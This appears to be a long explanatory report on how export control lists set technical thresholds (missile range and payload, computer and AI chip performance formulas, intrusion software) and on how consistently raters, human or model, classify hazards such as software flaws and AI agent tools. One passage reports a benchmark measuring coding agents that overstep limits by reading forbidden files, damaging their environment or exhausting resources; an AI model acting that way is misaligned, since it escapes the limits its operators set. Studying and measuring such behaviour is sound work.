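The classification doesn't settle whether a sale may go ahead. Under EU rules, exporting anything in Annex I always requires authorisation, while under US rules the need for a licence also depends on the destination. Once an exporter applies, officials consider the particular transaction. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) sets out the six factors that the MTCR's guidelines list for missile-related goods. They include the recipient country's missile and space programmes, the assessed end use, and the risk of the goods reaching terrorists. The supplier may also need assurances that the buyer will not modify, copy or pass on the items without consent.

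The division of labour is sensible because far more people can check a range or a barrel length from documents than can judge whether a foreign ministry is telling the truth about its plans. That judgement can also change from one month to the next without anyone having to rewrite the list.

### Goods that are not on the list

No list is complete, so governments also have *catch-all controls*, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. These differ from the catch-all paragraphs in step 4, which are part of the list. In the US, exporters can send an EAR99 item to most places without a licence, but may need one for a restricted buyer, use or destination. MTCR members must require authorisation for an unlisted item once the government has told the exporter that it may be intended to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

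Article 4 of the EU regulation has a similar rule. It covers weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. If the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be for one of these uses, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether the export needs a licence.

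Member states can set stricter rules. In the Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium, an exporter needs a licence if there are grounds to suspect one of these uses, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

Catch-all controls close gaps that a list of technical features will always have, but they apply less consistently. Two companies selling the same unlisted pump to the same buyer may have different duties because only one has heard a rumour about the buyer. A company that asks its customers few questions will also have fewer grounds for suspicion, and so fewer duties, unless the law punishes it for not asking.

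### How the lists change

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement hold a plenary meeting each year and change their lists by consensus, so one member can block an addition. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists that year. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions, but a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on the blocked items anyway.

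The MTCR also works by consensus, and its changes can be very small. The March 2024 edition of its annex is 82 pages long and marks a change to only one entry, on maraging steel, a very strong alloy.

The EU normally updates Annex I once a year. The Commission adopts the new version, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have two months to object. The 2025 update incorporated decisions the international groups made in 2024. It also added items that EU member states supported but those groups could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The next update, mostly reflecting decisions from 2025, took effect on 20 November 2026. A new international control can therefore take a year or so to reach EU law.

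BIS can move faster because it needs nobody else's agreement to amend the US list. It published an interim rule on drones in the Federal Register (2026) that January. The rule took effect the day it was filed, and BIS invited comments afterwards. A final rule followed in August. Among other things, it raised the endurance cut-off in 9A012, the main entry for civilian drones, from 30 minutes to three hours. A drone below that limit, with a range under 300 km and no specially sensitive equipment, is now subject only to anti-terrorism controls, so exporters can send it to most countries without a licence.

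When countries must agree by consensus to change a control list, the list changes slowly and is hard for one country to change for its own benefit. A government that sets its own rules can keep them up to date with technology, but it can also loosen a control when its manufacturers are losing sales.

### Range and payload: the missile test

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) aims to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States and six other countries founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its best-known test rates an item by what it could do. Any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of 500 kg or more over 300 km or more falls in Category I, which covers the most sensitive items. The founders chose 500 kg because it is roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead.

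Governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items, whatever their purpose, and approve them only rarely. They have more freedom with Category II, which includes complete rockets and drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload, along with many components.

Category I groups vehicles regardless of how they are labeled. It puts space launchers and scientific sounding rockets with ballistic missiles, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. It also puts target drones and reconnaissance drones with cruise missiles.

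The definitions of range and payload follow the same logic. Range is the furthest the vehicle's design allows it to travel on a full load of fuel. For a drone, this means a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and height, in still air. Under the annex, governments should disregard operating restrictions and limits imposed by data links, so a maker can't escape Category I by promising that the drone will stay within 250 km of its operator, or by supplying a radio that reaches no further. A reconnaissance drone's payload includes its cameras and other mission equipment, because a buyer could use that weight for something else. It even includes a recovery parachute if someone could remove it without damaging the structure.

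A vehicle's range and payload also depend on each other, since an aircraft can carry less fuel and more cargo. The annex therefore tells governments to take account of the ability to trade one off against the other. A rough calculation shows why. For an aircraft in steady cruising flight, engineers can estimate the range with a version of the Breguet equation:

range = K × ln(M / (M − F))

Here M is the mass at take-off, F is the mass of fuel burned, ln is the natural logarithm, and K is a distance that depends on how efficient the engine and airframe are. An imaginary survey drone has a K of 3,000 km, a maximum take-off mass of 2,000 kg and an empty mass of 1,200 kg, which leaves 800 kg to divide between fuel and payload.

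| Payload | Fuel | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kg, as advertised | 500 kg | 860 km |
| 500 kg | 300 kg | 490 km |
| 600 kg | 200 kg | 320 km |

The drone's brochure accurately lists a 300 kg payload, well under the limit. But if the airframe can hold the extra load, the drone could carry 500 kg nearly 500 km, which puts it in Category I. Checking the advertised payload and range separately against their limits would miss this.

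The test is strict about limits that could disappear after the sale. This suits exports because the buyer has the vehicle and can remove a software lock or replace a radio. Limits that someone else controls, such as a bank's refusal to make large transfers for pay_invoice, are a different case.

The test has one large exemption, for manned aircraft, that isn't based on capability. A fighter jet can carry far more than 500 kg much further than 300 km, but it isn't subject to the presumption of denial because it has a pilot.

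### How the United States reinterpreted the test

Large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper meet both limits, so they are in Category I with ballistic missiles. From 2017 the United States tried to persuade the other members to relax the rule for some drones. A 2018 proposal would have moved drones below a certain speed to Category II, but the other members did not adopt it, even after several rounds of technical changes.

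In July 2020 the first Trump administration, acting alone, announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* named the Reaper, the Predator and the Global Hawk as examples. According to BIS's *UAV Policy Update*, drones under the Commerce Department's authority kept the same code, and exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada. But officials would now review applications case by case, without the strong presumption of denial.

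The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025. The State Department said it would review drone requests much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft, case by case and under its general arms sales policy. The reported wording contains no speed limit. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) described the change as a way to sidestep the MTCR and linked it to a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The Reaper was already slow enough to qualify under the 2020 policy, so for that drone the announcement seems to have signaled easier approvals more than it changed the formal rule.

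The department acted partly to make American drones more competitive abroad, according to Kuramitsu (2025) in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. An unnamed official spoke of no longer "ceding that space to Turkey and China". The department also told Congress that controls had to keep pace with technology, now that drones are common on the battlefield.

The change also has a respectable case on safety grounds. If a country can buy an F-16, it is hard to see why a slower aircraft without a pilot should face a stricter rule. Two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, was more worried about the precedent. He warned in 2018 that loosening the rule for drones could help to justify loosening it later for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional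 warheads, since armies increasingly use those in ordinary warfare too. The day after the 2025 announcement, the Washington Institute (2025) welcomed it but noted that nobody yet knew which drones the government would consider acceptable to export, or to whom.

The United States changed the consequences of being in Category I without needing to dispute a single measurement. The Reaper's payload and range were the same after the announcement as before, and the MTCR annex still put it in Category I. Because the regime is voluntary, the other members could object but could not overrule the decision. Precise technical criteria make it hard to argue about which class an item belongs in, but they do much less to stop an interested party from deciding that the class no longer matters.

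The Commerce Department still uses the old threshold. Its August 2026 rule lets exporters send some long-range drones to close allies under a licence exception, but not drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

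## What happens when a control list sets a technical threshold?

The missile limits of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range have lasted since 1987, partly because the weight of a crude nuclear warhead hardly changes. Computers and AI chips improve every year, and a chip maker can alter a design to comply with a new rule. Software has no weight or range to measure. Governments have tried to set technical thresholds for all three, and had different problems with each.

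### Computers that outgrew their limits

In the 1990s the United States rated computers for export with a formula called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence for any machine above a certain threshold, which was lower for sales to countries such as China, India and Russia than for sales to allies.

Officials kept having to raise it. The limit for civilian buyers in those countries was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 and rose 27-fold in six years. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, raised it to 28,000 in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) so that the rules would reflect technological progress. Fifteen months later the president announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the office that audits the US government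 for Congress.

Ordinary business machines had caught up with the old limits, and licensing them all would have achieved little. But the danger at any given level remained. A weapons simulation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 still needed 10,000 in 2002, and by then far more people could run it. The government raised the limits each time because it could no longer keep such machines from anyone, not because it had found them harmless.

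GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 relaxation of computer export controls relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for calling the machines uncontrollable and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them. Officials justified the 1999 increase in the limit by arguing that the computers were "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO told Congress in 2000 that it could not assess this argument because neither law nor regulation defined the two terms. The government thus had no precise test for when to change the limit, even though it rated the computers precisely.

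Buyers could also get round the limit by combining machines. GAO's *Export Controls* report of December 2000 called the system "ineffective" because it controlled computers one at a time. The limit for countries of concern was then 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already reached 70,000 by linking uncontrolled computers with readily available parts. A €500 cap on the office assistant's pay_invoice tool has the same weakness if the assistant can make two payments of €499.

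The formula itself was wearing out too. In principle a higher MTOPS figure meant more raw speed, but it did not show how well a machine would do a particular job. By 2006 the measure was hard to calculate and ranked newer designs badly, according to the US notice in the Federal Register (2006) that replaced it. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on a substitute the previous December, called adjusted peak performance (APP):

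APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is the peak speed of each processor, in trillions of high-precision calculations a second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, a type common in specialised scientific machines, and 0.3 for all others. A computer with 100 ordinary processors, each with a peak speed of 0.02, scores 100 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6, which was under the first limit of 0.75. With vector processors of the same speed, it scores 1.8 and would have needed a licence.

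The new formula was easier to apply, and it gave commodity hardware a lower weight. It did not deal with clusters, because it leaves out processors joined only by an ordinary network. The limit also kept going out of date, and by late 2023 the US limit had reached 70, more than 90 times the original figure.

### AI chips built to fit under the line

In October 2022 BIS added an entry, 3A090, for the chips that companies use to train AI models. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second.

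Within about a month Nvidia had announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that met every condition, so Nvidia could reduce the link speed and keep all the computing power. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train a model together, but apparently not enough for the control to work. A year later, BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

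Exporters had also struggled to apply the 2022 test because it counted "operations", which the rule did not define and which chip companies count in different ways. BIS agreed that the wording was ambiguous and considered writing a manual, but decided to change the measure instead. The replacement also caused some confusion. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed condition, but the new entry does not contain it, and the National Law Review (2023) reported that BIS had removed it.

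The 2023 entry uses two quantities:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different precision. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give 4,800. If a chip's score varies with precision, the highest score counts. Die area measures the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, counting only those made with advanced, non-planar transistors.

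A chip designed or marketed for data centres is in the entry if it fits any row below. Class *a* is the stricter one.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density rows block the obvious workaround of buying more, smaller chips. Suppose a maker cuts an 800 mm² design with a TPP of 6,000 into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of only 2,000, but its density is still 7.5, so it still needs a licence. Cutting the design into four gives chips with a TPP of 1,500, which don't need a licence, but the buyer has to link more of them to do the same work.

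Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was also below these limits. It appears to use the same 814 mm² die as the much faster H200, with most of the computing power switched off.

| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989.5 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |

The operation counts already include the factor of 2. The H200 scores more than three times the main limit. The H20 scores 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is below the 3.2 at which a chip with its score would be controlled.

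This redesign gave up much more than the A800 had, since the H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's computing performance. But Nvidia kept the memory fast. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100, the controlled chip Nvidia had based it on. Memory speed matters a lot when a company runs a finished model for its users, and neither TPP nor density measures it. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 after all, and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed.

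The entry also exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Nvidia reduced the TPP of a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, to just under that figure. Because the exemption depends partly on marketing, two chips with the same circuits could be treated differently, as two identical drone brackets can be under the "specially designed" test.

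### The chip rules in late 2026

On 15 January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy for chips well above the 2023 limits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some exports to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H20 had exposed the lack of a memory bandwidth limit in the earlier rules, but the new limit is high enough that the H20 and much faster chips fall below it.

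BIS named two products that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,800. President Trump had announced in December that the government would allow sales of these two chips in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The government therefore seems to have set the threshold to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed the A800 and H20 to fit existing thresholds.

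An applicant must meet other conditions. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, and the recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese companies could get around it by renting computing power in other countries, and in 2023 BIS replied that it shared the concern. A rule on remote access followed on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for controlled chips, wherever they are going, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which by the arithmetic above takes 758 H200s.

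The rule applies the lesson of the computer clusters by adding up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting one large service between two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, already suggests that operators assess whether to keep the computing they provide to Chinese customers separate from the rest. The same rule requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because buyers there might pass chips on.

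### Intrusion software, a line with no number

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry that described what software does. They wanted to target companies that sell spyware to governments. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) gives "state trojans" as one popular name for these products.

To count as *intrusion software*, software must be specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It must also either take or change data, or alter the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The members listed the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself, so the control does not cover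 someone who merely carries an infected laptop across a border.

Spyware fits this description, and so does a lot of defensive work. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and the testers use software that generates and delivers attacks. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to explain how to exploit it before the company can reproduce and repair it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

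In May 2015 BIS proposed to adopt the entry in the United States. The legal newsletter The Government Contractor noted that BIS counted penetration testing products among the items covered. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. An export lawyer writing on the Export Law Blog (2015) called the Wassenaar definition too broad. Google told BIS that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences because its engineers discuss software flaws across borders every day.

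The critics were right about how broad the description was, but it was not exactly wrong, because a penetration testing kit can do what an attacker's kit does. The difference is whether the network's owner has agreed. A warning label on both kits would have been fair. The damage would have come from requiring a licence for work where a few weeks' delay leaves a security hole open.

BIS withdrew the proposal, and the US government renegotiated the wording with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to three main amendments. The entry now covers tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than "operation" and "communication with". It excludes software that only delivers updates with the owner's authorisation. It also lets people share the relevant technology freely when they are disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an attack. The last two changes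 depend on consent and purpose, which nobody can determine from the code. The United States adopted the entry in 2021, with a licence exception for cybersecurity work.

The entry did reach some of its intended targets. EU countries had adopted it earlier, and in 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments.

A numerical limit can be too broad as well. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule pointed out that its phrase "bitwise operations" might describe almost any data processing, including what a network router does. BIS replied that it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment.

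### When buyers can go elsewhere

Even an accurate, up-to-date threshold achieves little if buyers can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the controls. Export officials call this *foreign availability*. It depends on both quality and quantity, so one comparable machine in a foreign catalogue is not enough to establish it.

Companies that want a looser rule have a reason to say that foreign rivals are ready to take their sales, and the claim can be weaker than it sounds. *Export Controls* (GAO, 1998) found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market for high-performance computers. Those subsidiaries had to follow US rules, so many of the "foreign" computers were already controlled.

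The argument is stronger for chips, partly because a control can create the competition that later undermines it. One commenter on the 2022 rule wrote that it had given "a significant boost" to China's own suppliers of materials. Another warned that foreign manufacturers would avoid American parts and tools so that they wouldn't need American licences. BIS answered that it had chosen items that China needed and did not make, and that it would adjust the controls as this changed. That is a reasonable way to choose a target, but it means each threshold will work only for a limited time, depending on how fast Chinese companies catch up.

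Intrusion tools are even harder to contain. A skilled team can write them anywhere, and neither China nor Israel belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, although Israel follows its lists. A licence requirement in member countries can restrain established companies that need export papers, but it does much less to restrain a small group that sells code online.

### Why officials still use thresholds

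Despite these problems, a threshold is easier to check than a judgement about danger. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample of chips from each shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory measures the chips' performance and memory speed.

The 2023 formula also uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, so a company can't quote a low figure to the government and a high one to customers. Checks like these need a well-defined quantity. The 2022 version also included a number, but exporters could not agree on how to calculate their scores.

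Thresholds also let companies know whether a design will be restricted before they spend money on it. The 2022 rule extended its restrictions to anything elsewhere on the list that met or exceeded the new chip limits. Companies objected that their compliance systems could not handle such an open-ended phrase, and BIS replaced it with new paragraphs in nine named entries. Vague rules may also lead cautious firms to refuse legitimate sales. The drawback of clear thresholds is that Nvidia knew exactly how much to remove from the A800 and the H20.

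Some redesigns do lower the danger, though, so a redesign doesn't always mean the limit has failed. The A800 was almost entirely a way around the rules, while the H20 was partly that and partly a real reduction in danger.

The density rule also made the H20 an expensive way to comply. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 avoids the licence requirement only if its density is below 3.2, so it needs a die of at least 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 mm². That is close to the largest die that standard chip-making equipment can print. To sell the most computing power allowed without a licence, Nvidia had to use about as much silicon as in an H200 for less than a sixth of the performance. Under the 2022 rule, it had only needed to reduce link speed.

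Delaying a buyer can be useful even if the buyer eventually gets the technology. One critic of the 2022 rule argued that China could develop advanced chips for its weapons anyway, but conceded that this would take longer and cost a lot. BIS made a similar point when companies asked for more notice, saying that a six-month wait would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment it was trying to withhold. It is hard to say how much the chip limits have delayed China, because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built without them.

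## Do different raters reach the same rating?

Two laboratories that test the same AI chip should get nearly the same figure for its computing performance. No instrument can measure how much power a tool like send_email gives an agent, so a person or a language model has to read what the tool does and pick a level. Two careful raters may pick different levels. Researchers have measured how often raters disagree about software flaws, AI incidents, medical advice and, in 2026, agent tools.

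### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. It overstates how well raters agree when they give almost everything the same label.

Suppose two people sort the same 100 tools into safe and dangerous. Each calls 85 tools safe, and their labels match for 80:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: safe** | 75 | 10 |
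| **Rater A: dangerous** | 10 | 5 |

Eighty percent sounds respectable. But if both had drawn labels at random, keeping their 85-to-15 proportions, they would still have matched on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the tools. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

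Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance. For the table, κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. If each rater had called 50 tools safe, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for calling agreement strong, and notes that many texts use 0.80.

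The gap between 0.22 and 0.6 would matter to a firm that locked down every tool its rater called dangerous. In the table, at least one rater calls 25 tools dangerous, but both do so for only 5 of them, so the firm would lock down mostly different tools depending on which rater it hired. In the 50–50 case, at least one rater would call 60 tools dangerous, and both would do so for 40 of them.

Kappa can be very low even when raters usually agree, if one label is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, compares the judgements of a Google model, Gemini-3-Flash, with those of people. Kappa was 0.85 for violations in reading files, but −0.01 for damage to the computing environment and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. In some kinds of task, agents hardly ever did either of the last two, so a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down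 to about zero despite high raw agreement.

Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For example, *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) used it to check labels that security analysts had given to known software flaws. With two labels, chance agreement under AC1 is twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255. The table's score is then 0.73 instead of 0.22. Kappa seems the better warning for danger ratings, because the rare label is the one that matters, but anyone who reports either figure should also report how common each label was.

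Weighted kappa counts a disagreement between "low" and "medium" as smaller than one between "low" and "high". Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters by counting the pairs that agree. If six of eight raters call a tool narrow and two call it general-purpose, 16 of the 28 possible pairs agree, or 57%. Fleiss' kappa averages these shares over all the tools, then corrects for chance. Krippendorff's alpha also handles more than two raters and can take account of ordered levels. High agreement on any of these measures doesn't show that the ratings are valid.

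### The severity score for software flaws

Security teams have long rated software flaws, a hazard that resembles an agent tool. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score is meant to describe qualities of the flaw that stay the same wherever the software runs, and a separate, optional score adjusts for a particular installation. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity and not risk. A danger rating for tools would try to do something similar.

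The rater answers eight questions about how near the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether another user must act, whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, and how badly the attack would affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score, and each range of scores has a fixed label, with "critical" starting at 9.0. According to the specification, the result should not depend on who scores it.

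Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested whether different raters reach the same CVSS rating. They first asked experienced users, three in a discussion and 18 in a survey, where raters tend to disagree. They then recruited 196 current CVSS users, who had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each person scored four real flaws or weaknesses from written descriptions. The researchers focused their analysis on three of the eight CVSS questions.

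| Question | Flaw | Answers | Agreement (Finn's coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack come from? | Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Where does the attack come from? | Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Must another user act? | Web page attack through a link | 76% yes | 0.25 |
| Must another user act? | Web page attack stored on the site | 58% yes | 0.02 |
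| Does the damage spread (scope)? | Five different flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes | 0.04 to 0.08 |

One participant said of the scope question, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Finn's coefficient compares the variance of the answers with the variance of random answers. For a yes-or-no question, a 60–40 split has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, against 0.25 for coin tosses, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04.

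The other disagreements were more reasonable. A malicious PDF arrives over the network but does its damage when somebody opens it on a local machine, so raters could defend either answer. In the stored attack, hidden code runs for everyone who visits the page, and some raters thought that merely visiting didn't count as doing something. It does count in the official examples, but few raters seem to have known that.

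The study probably overstates the problems with a typical CVSS question, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experts had already found troublesome. They left out the questions about how much harm an attack would do, since the answers depend too much on the setting. Participants still complained 67 times that they lacked the context to answer those questions, compared with nine times for the question about scope. A danger rating for tools is mostly a judgement of how much harm is possible, so it would rely on the part of CVSS that the study did not test.

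Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original items again, mixed with two new ones so that the old ones stood out less. For 68% of them, the severity band of at least one repeated item changed. By the study's own counts, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed (43%). Since 27 went up and 24 went down, the raters had not become stricter or more lenient overall. Where a score was near the edge of a band, one different answer could have changed the band. Two different raters are unlikely to agree more often than one rater agrees with himself.

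Hiring more senior raters would not help much either. Neither years of CVSS work nor FIRST's training courses made a measurable difference to how well people matched the official answers. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The best predictor of a rater's performance was how many of seven documented cases they could answer correctly. All the personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation.

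A few raters also decided on a score first and then chose answers to produce it, which a formula does little to prevent. One participant couldn't get a low enough score for a minor weakness, so they arbitrarily chose the answer for attacks that need physical access.

Earlier studies found similar results. Wunder and colleagues report that when Holm and Afridi surveyed 384 people about an older version of CVSS, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from the US government's vulnerability database. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), Allodi and colleagues gave 73 people a short course on CVSS and 90 minutes to score 30 flaws. The 19 security professionals did better than the 19 students with security training on only one question, whether another user must act, though both groups did clearly better than the 35 students without such training.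 On some questions, 30% to 60% of the answers differed from the official ones. Most were off by a single step, and the final severity scores were only slightly off. Because errors in different directions cancel, final scores can look more consistent than the answers used to calculate them.

### AI incidents, medical advice and export codes

Classifying a harm that has already happened should be easier than rating one that might happen. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five AI security incidents with a taxonomy they had helped to design. The average overlap between their tags (tags in common divided by all tags used) was 0.71. That is decent for open-ended tagging, but the measure doesn't correct for chance, and five incidents is a tiny sample. The researchers disagreed most about the type of harm, a subject two of them knew much less about than the third.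 ChatGPT's overlap with the human tags was only about 0.55.

Annotators for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, have also disagreed when applying a harm taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown policy centre. The taxonomy defines *tangible* harm as requiring an observable injury, loss or damage. Its designers worked through repeated rounds of definitions, examples and clarifying questions. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), this reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because people's different cultural and personal experiences affect what they count as harm.

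The database also hosts several competing taxonomies, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. This matters for validity as well as reliability, because the natural way to check whether tools rated "high" are more dangerous would be to see which tools turn up in serious incidents, and that requires classifying the incidents consistently.

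Raters in one medical study agreed more about risks they could identify from fixed cues in the wording than about risks that called for clinical judgement. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three language models scored 1,200 responses from patient-facing AI systems for several kinds of risk. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.53 and 0.71 for the four categories with fixed cues, such as how an answer expresses a dose or tells a patient to start a treatment. It fell to 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, which both require clinical judgement. In these two categories, the models disagreed about whether the problem was there at all, not just about how serious it was. Since the raters were models, the study can't show how well doctors would have agreed.

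Export classification probably divides in the same way. Two exporters will rarely disagree about whether a shotgun barrel measures 18 inches. They might disagree about whether a bracket is "specially designed" for a military drone, and in 2022 chip companies could not agree on how to count "operations". This is an inference from the wording of the entries and one known dispute, not a measured rate of disagreement. To measure the rate, somebody would have to give many classifiers the same product files and stop them from conferring, much as the CVSS researchers did.

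### How well people could label agent tools

Stein had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, label every agent tool in his collection, then compared a sample of its labels with human ones. He recruited 14 raters with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Eight labelled a random set of 100 tools, and six labelled a random set of 100 MCP servers, all without seeing the model's answers first. Earlier work of this kind had asked people whether the model's choice was acceptable, which is a much easier test to pass.

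| Label | Options | Match between people and the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct impact of a tool | Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Functionality, where direct impact matched | 11 finer types | 85% | 0.5 |
| Generality of a server | Narrow or general-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Payment autonomy of a server | Five levels | 83% | 0.42 |
| Work domain of a tool | 12 domains | 74% | 0.57 |
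| Work domain of a server | 12 domains | 78% | 0.32 |

The percentages measure agreement between people and the model, while the kappas seem to measure agreement among people. A caption in the paper describes kappa as agreement across the human validators, and the main text calls one of the values "human-human", but the wording elsewhere could also mean agreement with the model. If the two columns do compare different pairs of raters, we can't use the formula for kappa to calculate one from the other.

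The functionality figure also overstates agreement, because it excludes every tool whose direct impact the person and the model labelled differently. The person and the model agreed on both labels for about 69% of the tools (0.81 × 0.85).

A kappa of 0.7 for direct impact is good. People with technical training can mostly agree on whether a tool reads, calculates or acts, at least when they label single tools. When Stein's raters judged whole servers, which often mix tools of different kinds, kappa dropped to 0.5.

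The weak agreement on generality is more worrying, because this label separates run_shell from a tool with one fixed job, and raters who can't agree on it will have trouble agreeing on danger. Only about a fifth of the servers are general-purpose, and this skew probably lowers kappa, as in the table of 100 tools.

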